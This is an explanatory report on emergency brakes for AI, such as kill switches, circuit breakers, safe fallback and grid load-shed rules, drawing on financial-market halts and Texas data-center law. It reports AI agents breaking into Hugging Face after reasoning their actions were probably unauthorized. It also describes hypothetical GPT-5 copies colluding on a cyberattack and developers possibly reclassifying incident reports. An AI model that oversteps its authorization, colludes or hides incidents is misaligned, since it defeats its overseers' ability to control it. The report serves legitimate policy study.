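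DeepMind's design requires an operator with authority over the whole market, and often there may be no such operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents can control all of them. In a marketplace shared by several companies, each company controls only its own agents, and any wider control depends on rules the companies have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

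Even a trigger with a good indicator can have nobody to carry it out. For example, agents from forty companies might together overload a hospital booking system, with each company responsible for an equal share of the traffic. If one company withdraws its agents, it reduces the load by 2.5 percent and loses business to the other thirty-nine. Unless the companies have agreed in advance to halt together, each has reason to wait for the others.

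Payment networks might offer a way to act on all AI agents at once. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes withdrawing agents' access to systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe. Enforcement would not have to be perfect, because a few networks carry so much of the traffic. This would work best against agents that need to buy things. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used free public web services and login credentials they had found online, so cutting off their payments would probably have made little difference.

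### The Bank of England and AI traders

The Bank of England has also begun to consider brakes on AI in financial markets. In April 2026 it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was running scenario analysis and simulations of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). One focus was "herding", where many traders make the same move at once. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied.

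In *Agents of change*, a June speech to a central banking forum in Portugal, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) discussed AI agents that trade and make payments. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her as asking whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank now accepts that existing rules may be inadequate. So far the Bank has raised the idea for study but has not proposed a specific trigger.

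FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports Breeden's concern that similar agents could respond to the same events in similar ways and amplify market swings. If a thousand funds use agents built on one model, and the model misreads a central bank announcement, they may all sell within seconds. Each fund's own limits might look prudent, because no fund can see that the others are about to sell too. Breeden also considers it unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes.

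Among current proposals for AI, Breeden's comes closest to using an external indicator, since anyone can observe a fall in share prices. But it also requires that faulty AI models caused the fall, which cannot be determined from prices. A halt based on prices alone would be an ordinary trading halt, which exchanges have used for decades with mixed results and which stops human traders too. It would also leave the faulty model running everywhere outside the market.

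### When a circuit breaker cannot help

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that some harms may be beyond the reach of any such brake. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, study groups of AI agents that depend on the same underlying model. They treat a circuit breaker as a controller that has to choose when to intervene based on incomplete readings from monitors.

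One paper proves that no policy of monitoring and intervention changes the probability that an irreversible, system-wide catastrophe eventually happens. That probability depends only on the hazard rate, the rate at which such events occur. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). At 2 percent a year, the chance over ten years is about 18 percent, no matter how sensitive the circuit breaker is. Halving the hazard rate lowers the chance to about 10 percent, but this requires measures taken in advance, such as permanently removing a dangerous function or reducing the number of companies that depend on one model.

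The proof assumes that the controller cannot affect when the irreversible step occurs. This is reasonable for an agent that publishes a stolen database in a single action, without warning. It fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, because the agents there left signs for weeks, and stopping the tests on June 27 would probably have prevented the break-in two weeks later. The result is therefore a serious limit on brakes against sudden harm, but a much smaller one when harm builds up in visible stages.

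Casualty counts are difficult to use as a trigger because they rise only after people have died. A trigger set at ten deaths cannot save the first ten people, but it can save others if the same fault would go on killing people, as with a faulty medical agent used in many hospitals.

### Safe fallback

A proposal called safe fallback would have regulators require AI companies to prepare replacements for their AI in advance, much as hospitals must have backup power. The replacements are meant to limit the harm that a halt does to people who depend on the AI.

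The proposal's own example dates from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model and GPT-5 was still hypothetical. A company uses GPT-5 to watch for attacks on its computers. OpenAI then receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, so it can no longer trust them to defend anyone. The response would go as follows:

1. OpenAI notifies customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefense and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, adjusting the format of the prompts to suit the older model.
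2. OpenAI makes its detection of attempted jailbreaks more sensitive, and the customer brings in human security experts to provide extra monitoring.
3. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may also move other kinds of work from GPT-5 to GPT-4.
4. GPT-5 returns after OpenAI has stopped the threat, analyzed it and fixed the cause.

OpenAI and its customers would have worked out and tested these steps beforehand. The trigger in the example is a credible report, which somebody has to assess. The same preparations would work with an automatic trigger, and they would make false alarms less disruptive, since customers would get a weaker service instead of none.

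How weak the fallback should be is an open question. A much older model is less likely to be dangerous, but it may be unable to do the work. If companies have built their operations around newer models, going back several generations could be almost as disruptive as a shutdown. Single-task systems might do better, but someone would have to build and maintain one for each important use.

The fallback might also share the fault, since a jailbreak that works on the newest model may work on its predecessor, particularly if the company trained both in similar ways. Nagaraj and Lee's work points to the same problem, because redundancy gives little protection when every copy depends on the same underlying model. Using a different company's model would reduce this risk. According to a report carried by Euronext, the Bank of England is considering a similar "enhanced recovery" arrangement for banks,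 in which one bank could take over another's basic functions. A second AI provider would need enough spare capacity for a sudden influx of customers, and permission to handle their data.

Hugging Face was already investigating the intrusion with open-source models it ran itself when OpenAI made contact, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Withdrawing OpenAI's models would not have interrupted that investigation.

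Services differ greatly in how much downtime they can tolerate. A student can wait a day for an AI tutor, but a self-driving car or a machine handling delicate equipment may not be able to wait a few seconds. Services that cannot wait need a fallback already loaded on idle servers. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers, its fallback needs a quarter as much computing power, and a tenth of the work cannot wait. The company would have to keep about 25 servers ready at all times. The rest of the work could move to the fallback more slowly, on servers freed by suspending the model. To decide which work moves first, the company has to know what its customers use the model for, which it often may not.

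Safe fallback also covers only models on servers that the company controls. If a model's weights have leaked, or its developer has released them publicly, switching customers to an older version does not stop copies running on other servers. Safe fallback could still help indirectly, because authorities can shut down a suspicious data center more readily when the services it hosts can move elsewhere.

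### What evidence should trigger a halt

Barnett and Scher, who proposed the international Off Switch, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Even with such a switch, people would have to decide what evidence should lead them to use it. A clear warning sign might not settle the question, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means.

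OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but OpenAI's findings support at least two readings. In later tests, the agents' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products. That makes the incident look like a badly protected test, in which case OpenAI should improve the protection and restart. But some of the agents had produced reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorized and then gone ahead. To someone worried about AI systems escaping control, the hundredfold drop may only show that good behavior depends on the right instructions, and that training should stop until the agents behave well without them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued.

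Prior beliefs can produce such disagreements even between careful people. Suppose two officials agree that an incident like this is five times as likely in a world headed for a serious loss of control as in one that is not. Before the incident, the first put the chance of such a loss at 2 percent and the second at 30 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the first should now put it at about 9 percent and the second at about 68 percent. If both would halt AI development at 50 percent, only the second would now do so. They would disagree even more if the first also expected a halt to delay valuable medicines.

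Outsiders may not even have the same evidence. When OpenAI answered lawmakers' questions about the incident, it did not include a log of the hack, and Representative Greg Casar complained that the company was withholding information Congress had asked for.

If the officials agreed on a numerical trigger beforehand, they would avoid this argument during an emergency, but they would still have it when choosing the number. The first official would want a threshold high enough that ordinary accidents never reached it. The second would object that by the time an AI system had done that much damage, it might be too late to stop it.

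## Stock market trading halts

After the 1987 crash, US stock exchanges adopted numerical triggers for halting trading. Since 1988, trading in US shares has stopped automatically when a published index falls far enough, regardless of the cause or whether officials think a halt is wise. Traders can see the index nearing the threshold, so these rules also provide evidence of how people behave just before an automatic trigger fires. South Korea's rule restricting only computer-driven trading is the closest working precedent for reducing AI capability. It was triggered more often in 2026 than in the previous 24 years combined.

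### The US market-wide rule

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential commission then called for trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them the following year. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the current rule, which depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

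The original rule set its limits in index points. On October 27, 1997, the Dow dropped 350 points, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. Prices fell again as soon as trading resumed. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, the next limit, and the market closed early. The first halt had come after a fall of only 4.54 percent, because share prices had risen so far that a 350-point drop was no longer a crash. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the thresholds much higher. An AI trigger set at a fixed number of security incidents would likewise become easier to set off as the number of AI agents grew.

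The percentage rule first halted trading in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It did so on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, each time after a 7 percent fall, and on the first three days within minutes of the opening. In 1997 a second halt had followed the first, but none did on these days, even though the index closed about 12 percent down on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had run the rule or traded under it, so they were not neutral. The Federal Reserve was also announcing emergency support in those weeks, so it is hard to know how much of the calm came from the halts.

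### New York's limits on program trading

Program trading means buying or selling a basket of shares at once, usually by computer. One common form exploits gaps between the prices of shares and of index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. If the futures become cheaper than the shares, computers buy the futures and sell the shares. A fall in the futures market can therefore lower share prices within seconds.

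Many people blamed program trading for deepening the 1987 crash, and the New York Stock Exchange restricted it through its Rule 80A. Under the rule's "sidecar", the exchange held program orders in a separate file for five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. The rule's "collar" applied once the Dow had moved 50 points from its previous close. Traders exploiting gaps between share and futures prices could then sell a share only when its price had just risen, or buy only when it had just fallen, so that their orders did not push prices further in the same direction.

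The collar's trigger was also a fixed number of points, so it became easier to reach as the Dow rose. Fifty points was about 2.6 percent of the Dow at the start of 1988 but only about 0.5 percent at the start of 1999, so the collar came to apply on ordinary days. In 1999 the exchange abolished the sidecar and reset the collar to 2 percent. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that US regulators had found that halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth.

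In 2007 the exchange dropped the collar, which it no longer considered a meaningful way to deal with volatility. By then much of the trading in New York-listed shares had moved to other venues. The collar restricted only one strategy on one exchange, so investors could still sell in other ways or in other places. A company that restricts only its own AI agents would face a similar problem.

### How Korea's sidecar works

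South Korea introduced its sidecar in 1996 and still uses it. It takes effect when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies, move at least 5 percent from the previous close and stay there for one minute. The exchange then suspends program orders for five minutes, but only in the direction of the move. After a fall, it blocks computerized orders to sell baskets of shares but still accepts orders to buy them. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, and futures trading continues.

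The sidecar also fires on sharp rises. On October 27, 2026, it suspended program buying at 10:13 a.m., as optimism about AI and falling oil prices pushed shares up, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). This makes sense for a rule against sudden swings, since program trading can spread a surge as easily as a slump. But because some sidecars respond to rises, the total number of sidecars is not a count of crises.

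On Kosdaq, Korea's market for smaller companies, the sidecar triggers only when futures move 6 percent and the share index moves 3 percent in the same direction. By July 30, it had triggered 29 times in 2026, compared with 43 times on the main market, the KOSPI. The index requirement may have prevented some false triggers, but the higher futures threshold could also explain the difference.

### More than sixty sidecars in a year

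The KOSPI sidecar fired three times in 2025. In 2026, it had fired 62 times by November 25, compared with 60 times in the previous 24 years, according to Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). Edaily's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026) reports that it fired again on December 4, after the index opened almost 2 percent higher that day. The 2026 total is therefore at least 63, more than 25 times the annual average for those 24 years.

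The rule has not changed since 2001, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026), but the market has become more volatile. If daily price changes followed a bell curve and typically measured 1 percent, a move of at least 5 percent in either direction would happen about once in 7,000 years. If they typically measured 3 percent, it would happen on about one trading day in ten, or 24 times a year. Real markets produce more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, especially in calm years, but a threefold rise in volatility can still turn a rare emergency measure into a routine one. An AI trigger based on past outages or cyberattacks could also start activating routinely if such events became common.

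Many of the firings were arguably false trips. The sidecar exists to stop swings in futures from spreading to shares through program trading, but it measures only the swing. On July 29, for example, Korean shares fell after the chipmaker SK Hynix reported disappointing earnings, which would have given investors reason to sell even without program trading. Im also notes that the signal cannot distinguish real disruption from a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers.

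A trigger that fires often also becomes less useful as a warning. *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* (Seo, 2026) argues that an alarm that sounds every other day becomes everyday noise. The every-other-day figure combines the two markets, so it overstates how often either one set off the alarm. Even so, an AI company's customers would probably respond similarly, by building ways around a cutoff that kept interrupting them for no visible reason.

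### Whether the sidecar calms the market

On June 26, 2026, the KOSPI sidecar fired at 11:12 a.m. The index kept falling, and 58 minutes later the exchange halted the whole market, according to Herald Business (2026). Sidecars also failed to prevent full halts on July 28 and 29. Lee reports two explanations from critics: orders may pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and five minutes is too short to change anyone's mind about what shares are worth.

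These cases alone are weak evidence that the sidecar does not work, because they include only days when it visibly failed. From January 1 to July 30, 2026, the KOSPI had 43 sidecars but only nine full halts. Most sidecars therefore came on days without a full halt, although some of them followed price rises, which cannot trigger a full halt. Nobody knows how many of the remaining falls would have stopped without a sidecar. To find out, researchers would need to compare days when the fall in futures just reached 5 percent for a minute with days when it reached only 4.9 percent.

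Some observers think the critics expect too much of the sidecar. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that a correction was inevitable after such an overheated rise. On this view, the decline does not show that the sidecar failed, because the sidecar was never supposed to prevent it. This is a fair defense of a rule meant to slow the spread of futures swings, but the exchange would still have to show that the rule slows them.

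*올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (Park, 2026) reports that the Korea Exchange refused in July to abolish the sidecar but was open to improving it if necessary. One possible model is Hong Kong's system, in which a large move in a major stock over five minutes triggers five minutes of trading within a fixed price band. Trading continues, so investors still learn what others will pay. The equivalent for an AI service would be a rate limit.

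### Full halts and leveraged funds

Korea's full halt stops all trading in KOSPI shares and related futures and options for 20 minutes if the index stays at least 8 percent below its previous close for one minute. Further stages follow at 15 and 20 percent, and the 20 percent stage ends trading for the day, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026).

The rule dates from 2000. It halted trading only six times before 2026, then at least nine times that year by July 29. Herald Business links the two March halts to the conflict between the United States and Iran and to rising oil prices, and two of the June halts to fears about US interest rates and a sell-off in US technology shares.

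Seven of the nine came after late May, when Korea allowed funds that double the daily gain or loss of a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. Such a fund has to sell after a fall. Suppose it has 1 trillion won of investors' money and 2 trillion won of exposure to SK Hynix. If the stock drops 10 percent, the exposure falls to 1.8 trillion won and the investors' money to 0.8 trillion. The fund must then sell 0.2 trillion won of exposure to bring it down to 1.6 trillion, twice the investors' money. In general, a fund with assets *A* that multiplies the daily return *r* by *L* has to trade *L*(*L* − 1)*Ar*, in the same direction as the stock's move.

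Samsung and SK Hynix are so large that selling either one can pull down the whole index. In Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), Yuanta Securities analyst Lee Jae-won blamed the start of the July 13 fall on earnings and foreign banks' ratings, and its size partly on the leveraged funds. He also blamed derivatives and selling by foreign investors. The timing fits this account but does not prove it, since the index had also risen steeply and larger swings were likely.

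On July 29 the finance ministry said that concentrated trading in these funds had contributed to the volatility. It promised to cap how much of a portfolio small investors could put into them and to raise trading costs, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). The finance minister apologized to parliament for not examining the funds more carefully before launch. The government also wanted a legal basis for emergency measures, so the automatic halts had not removed the demand for discretionary powers.

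In 2026, officials scrutinized the funds more than the sidecar. In October, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service told lawmakers that reviewers had rushed their assessment of the funds to meet another regulator's policy schedule (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*).

The restrictions, the first of which were due on July 31, did not end the swings. After August 20, the KOSPI sidecar did not fire again until October 13, according to NewsTomato's *코스피, 4%대 급락…두 달 만에 매도 사이드카* (2026). It then fired 13 times in about six weeks. On November 23 it fired for the second session in a row amid worries about the AI sector, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The index jumped more than 6 percent the next day and fell sharply again the day after.

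Financial News counts twelve full trading halts before July 13, and the KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of them. The halts may not have caused these rises, because prices often rebound after a steep fall anyway. The pattern also became less reliable. After the halt on July 7, the index closed 4.9 percent down, and it lost another 5.4 percent the next day. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares were being forced to sell, and they still owed the money after the 20-minute halt.

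### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide halt on January 4, 2016, after a turbulent year in its stock market. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

The index reached both limits on the first day, falling from the first to the second in seven minutes of trading after the 15-minute halt. On January 7 it reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

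The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry, because another small fall would stop trading until the next morning. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which people's reactions to a known threshold make the trigger more likely to fire.

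China's experience is a striking example, but it is weak evidence because the shares might have fallen just as far without the rule. An AI trigger with several stages could still avoid the obvious mistake of setting thresholds too close together. If an agent loses web access at one threshold and is fully suspended almost immediately afterward at the next, the first step mainly prompts users to rush to use the agent before the suspension.

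### Why a halt can raise volatility

Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how a magnet effect can arise even when nobody panics and the market has no other flaws. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. One group has accurate beliefs, while the other becomes gloomier after bad news and more hopeful after good news. Each group knows what the other thinks but keeps its own opinion. They trade because they disagree, and whichever group is more optimistic at the time borrows money to buy extra shares.

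Without a halt, the share price is an average of optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists at 90, and optimists hold 80 percent of the wealth, the price is about 98.

In the model, a halt closes the market until the end of the trading period. Optimists who had borrowed to buy shares could not sell during the closure if more bad news arrived, and might be unable to repay their loans. They therefore have to repay before the market closes. Without borrowers to support the price, it must fall to what the pessimists will pay, which is 90 in this example, even though the pessimists hold only a fifth of the wealth.

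Optimists anticipate this and start selling as the price approaches the threshold. Their selling lowers the price and makes it react more strongly to news, which makes a halt more likely. The added probability is tiny when the price is far from the threshold, grows as the price gets closer, and disappears just before the price reaches it, when a halt is almost certain either way.

The approach of a halt can lower prices more when there are fewer pessimists, so a market in which nearly everyone is confident could fall the most. If each group held half the wealth, the normal price would be about 95, and the approach of a halt would lower it by only 5 points instead of 8.

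In the model, halts also help by limiting how far the market can fall in a day. This makes very large daily price ranges less likely, which can spare borrowers from forced sales. But prices are more volatile within the narrower range, so a regulator who looked only at the size of the daily fall would miss some of the harm.

The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, with Hao Xing as a fourth author, adds evidence from market data. As prices approached the threshold, volatility rose, sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, and trading activity jumped, all as the model predicts. This evidence supports the model, but prices usually approach a threshold on days when bad news is arriving quickly, which can cause the same effects.

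The published version also shows that a halt can leave investors better off overall if they trade mainly because some of them hold mistaken beliefs, since it prevents bets that would have hurt them. But if they trade mainly to share risk, for example when one group sells shares it cannot afford to lose money on, closing the market takes away useful protection. The case for a halt therefore depends on why investors are trading, which the share index does not show. Suspending an AI service raises the same difficulty, because its agents may be doing valuable work for one customer and harmful work for another.

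### Evidence from shorter pauses

Studies of pauses in single stocks are less discouraging. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examined pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but volatility rose afterwards.

European exchanges use a milder device called a volatility interruption. If the next trade in a stock would be at a price too far from recent ones, the exchange stops continuous trading and collects orders for a few minutes, then executes them together at one price. Investors can keep submitting orders, so they are not locked in as they are in Chen and colleagues' model, and much of the reason to rush to trade before the interruption is gone.

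*Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) examines more than 2,000 trading interruptions on the German exchange Deutsche Börse. During the interruptions, trading also fell on rival venues that stayed open, although the researchers had expected traders to move there. Volatility did not spread to those venues. Many traders, especially fast automated ones, apparently did not want to trade without prices from the main exchange.

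The results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' model, because collecting orders for one stock for a few minutes is far less threatening than closing the whole market for the day. The evidence suggests that the magnet effect depends heavily on what people lose when the trigger fires, and that short, partial measures with a clear end are safer than long closures.

### Using volatility as the trigger

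Some of the trouble in Korea comes from using a fixed percentage in a market whose normal swings have changed. The exchange could instead scale the threshold to recent volatility. A sidecar set at four times the typical daily move would fire at 4 percent in a calm market with typical moves of 1 percent, and at 12 percent when typical moves reached 3 percent. It would have fired much less often in 2026. But a 12 percent sidecar would come after the full halt at 8 percent, so the exchange would have to scale both. In a long crisis, the thresholds may also rise so far that large moves no longer trigger them.

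Exchanges could also halt or restrict trading whenever volatility is too high, no matter how far prices have fallen. This rule could catch a market that swings wildly but ends the day where it began. It might also weaken the magnet effect, because traders would find it harder to judge how close the limit was. But it could have suspended Korean program trading for much of the year. And in Chen and colleagues' model, the prospect of a closure raises volatility, so a volatility trigger could help cause the volatility that sets it off.

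Scaling an AI trigger would mean comparing an indicator with its recent level, such as power outages with the past month's average. This would prevent some false activations during a stormy season, but it would also make the trigger easier to defeat, since an attacker could raise the number of outages gradually.

### Would AI users rush toward a cutoff?

The magnet effect can occur only if people's reactions to a threshold move the indicator toward it. Most indicators proposed for AI would not move in this way. For example, if a trigger counts households without power, AI customers may rush to finish their work as the number rises, but their rushing would not cause more outages.

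The hurry could still be dangerous, because a company that expects to lose its agents within the hour might give them wider permissions or skip its usual checks. AI activity would then peak just as the danger was rising. Reducing AI capability without warning would prevent this but leave customers no time to prepare.

Customers who depend heavily on an AI service are like investors with borrowed money, because they lose the most from a closure. They would probably start moving work elsewhere before the threshold is reached. This would mostly help, since fewer people would depend on the system when it stopped, whereas a similar retreat from a stock market does harm by removing buyers.

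Users might also move to another company's AI. The German traders stayed away from rival venues because they needed the main exchange's prices, but a programmer who loses access to one model can usually continue with another. If the rival model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, the cutoff could increase the risk. A trigger covering all the leading models would avoid this but make each false alarm far more disruptive.

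The pile-up of orders that critics see in Korea would almost certainly happen with AI requests too. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and has the capacity for 200,000 more. A 20-minute suspension leaves about 333,000 requests waiting. If all of them return, the service needs 100 minutes to catch up. After a six-hour suspension, it would need 30 hours. The reset rule should bring back urgent work first and discard requests that no longer matter.

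Developers have different incentives from users. If a trigger would freeze training of new models, a developer that saw the threshold approaching might start its largest training run early. If the indicator depended on the developer's own incident reports, the developer might delay or reclassify them to keep the count below the limit while the real harm continued to grow.

Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who use data from before a halt existed can underestimate how often it will be triggered, and so set the limit too tight. For AI, such data could lead to either an underestimate or an overestimate, because rushed work could raise the number of real incidents above its historical level, while concealment could lower the reported number below it.

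Using a share index as the trigger would bring back the full magnet effect. Korean shares fell in November partly because of worries about the AI sector. If such a fall automatically reduced AI services, it would cut the revenue of the companies that sell them and of their chip suppliers. Investors who knew this would have a reason to sell before the index reached the threshold, and their selling would help push it there.

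## Data centers and grid emergencies in Texas and Virginia

Grid operators have long cut off customers when a physical reading passes a limit. A 2025 Texas law allows emergency cuts to the grid power of data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI models. In Virginia, data centers disconnected from the grid on July 22, 2026 without any order, because their own equipment reacted to a fault on a power line.

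### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to match customers' demand, which engineers call "load", at every moment. Alternating current in the United States has a frequency of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), which follows the speed of the generators. If load exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A sudden loss of load speeds them up and raises the frequency. The frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so one meter can detect a shortage hundreds of miles away.

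Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the lines, varies from place to place. It drops sharply near a short circuit and tends to rise when lines carry less power than usual. Because large swings in frequency or voltage can damage equipment, generators and many customers have devices that automatically disconnect them from the grid. A shortage can therefore grow into a blackout, because each generator that disconnects leaves more load on the others.

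As a last resort in a power shortage, grid operators use firm load shed, which means deliberately cutting off customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted power. Each megawatt (MW) they cut brings the grid one megawatt closer to balance, whatever caused the shortage. Operators can therefore act without first establishing who was at fault, which an official would have to do under the casualty test of the AI Kill Switch Act.

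### The Texas indicator

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that handles about 90 percent of the state's power demand. Its main indicator is operating reserves, the spare capacity it can call on at short notice. ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) sets out three levels of emergency:

- **Level 1:** Reserves fall below 2,500 MW, and ERCOT does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It starts more power plants and imports electricity from neighboring grids.
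- **Level 2:** Reserves fall below 2,000 MW with no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or the frequency stays below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes. ERCOT asks the public to save power and cuts supply to industrial customers it pays for this.
- **Level 3:** Reserves fall below 1,500 MW, or the frequency drops below 59.8 Hz for any length of time. ERCOT can then order firm load shed.

Low reserves give a warning while the grid is still in balance, whereas a low frequency means the shortage has already begun. The time conditions keep a brief dip from triggering the early levels, but the 59.8 Hz limit has no time condition, presumably because waiting would be too dangerous.

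ERCOT's staff tell each utility how many megawatts to cut, based on its share of past peak demand, and the utility chooses which customers lose power. If ERCOT orders a cut of 4,000 MW, a utility with a 10 percent share has to cut 400 MW. ERCOT does not oversee the utilities' plans for making these cuts.

ERCOT has ordered firm load shed only four times: 500 MW in December 1989, 1,000 MW in April 2006, 4,000 MW in February 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021. ERCOT estimates that one megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak times, so the 2021 cut equaled the demand of about five million homes. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power in that winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running. Texas lawmakers wanted new data centers to take more of the cuts in future emergencies.

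### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which took effect that June, gives ERCOT and the utilities several ways to reduce a data center's use of the grid. These methods differ in which loads they cover, how much notice the data center gets and whether it gets paid.

| Measure | Loads covered | Notice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Non-critical loads connected to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025 | No minimum; the utility confers with the customer where feasible | None specified |
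| Order to use backup power or curtail | New or expanded loads above 75 MW with on-site backup for at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" | None specified |
| Voluntary reserve service | Large loads of at least 75 MW | At least 24 hours | Yes, through competitive bidding |
| Conditions on sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New loads above 75 MW | 30 minutes to comply under the state's standard conditions | None |

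The Act sets no minimum size for firm load shed, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* also interprets that measure as covering all new non-critical loads at transmission voltage. Press reports, including Utility Dive's, give a minimum of 75 MW, but that figure applies to the other measures, and the state regulator may lower it for some of them.

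For firm load shed, ERCOT sends the order to the utility, which passes it to the customer. The utility must have a curtailment protocol and any necessary equipment in place before it connects the data center. This removes a problem officials could face with an AI system, where they have the authority to stop it but no practical way to do so.

Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require a data center either to run its own backup generators or to curtail its load. Both options reduce demand on the grid by the same amount. This order comes earlier in an emergency than firm load shed.

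A data center in the paid service stays curtailed until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let it return. The Act excludes customers who already cut their consumption when electricity prices rise, since ERCOT would otherwise pay for reductions it might have received for free.

The firm load shed provision exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. Cutting power to a gas facility could deprive power plants of fuel and deepen the shortage. The provision has no separate exemption for a data center whose AI service a hospital depends on, so the hospital would need its own fallback.

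The new firm load shed provision also excludes data centers connected before 2026, which limits its initial effect, though its potential is much larger. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy cited by Utility Dive, estimated in 2025 that up to half of an expected 35 gigawatts (GW) of Texas data center capacity could provide some emergency support by 2030. That would be as much as 17.5 GW (17,500 MW), not far short of the entire 2021 cut. The estimate assumes that the data centers are built, but many proposed projects will never go ahead.

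### The Crusoe order

The first major dispute under the Act concerned a 260 MW AI data center that the developer Crusoe planned in the Texas Panhandle in partnership with Google. It would share a grid connection with an existing 265.5 MW wind farm and another Crusoe data center of about the same size. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the arrangement in late July 2026, but only if the new data center could stop drawing grid power completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction.

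According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), Crusoe and its partners called this double-counting. The first data center already had to give up 265.5 MW in an emergency, equal to the wind farm's maximum output, and adding the second raised the total to 525.5 MW. They argued that the Act allowed the commission only to replace the generation the grid would lose through the arrangement.

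The commission considered where the wind power would go. If the wind farm were running at full output and only the first data center stopped, the second could use 260 MW of the wind power, leaving just 5.5 MW for the grid. Both have to stop for the public to get the benefit. ERCOT also warned that developers could otherwise attach a huge data center to a token generator and keep most of its load from being curtailed.

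Crusoe also objected that a shutdown within 30 minutes could cause data loss and hardware failures across its servers. The commission replied that the grid's needs come first, and regarded the risk as a commercial trade-off that Crusoe had accepted in return for a faster connection. This is reasonable for a company that knew the terms before it built, because it could save its work regularly and install equipment for an orderly stop. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for shutting down customers who never agreed to the terms, or machinery that stays dangerous if it stops before reaching a safe state.

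The data center will receive no money for emergency cuts and may not join any paid program for reducing load. Its developers argued that this ban deprived ERCOT of flexible demand. They won one concession, that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Utility Dive reports that the data center's operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes, and that the obligation to cut load includes physically opening the circuit breakers if necessary. Three to five years after the order, the companies must apply for a review of whether the conditions should continue.

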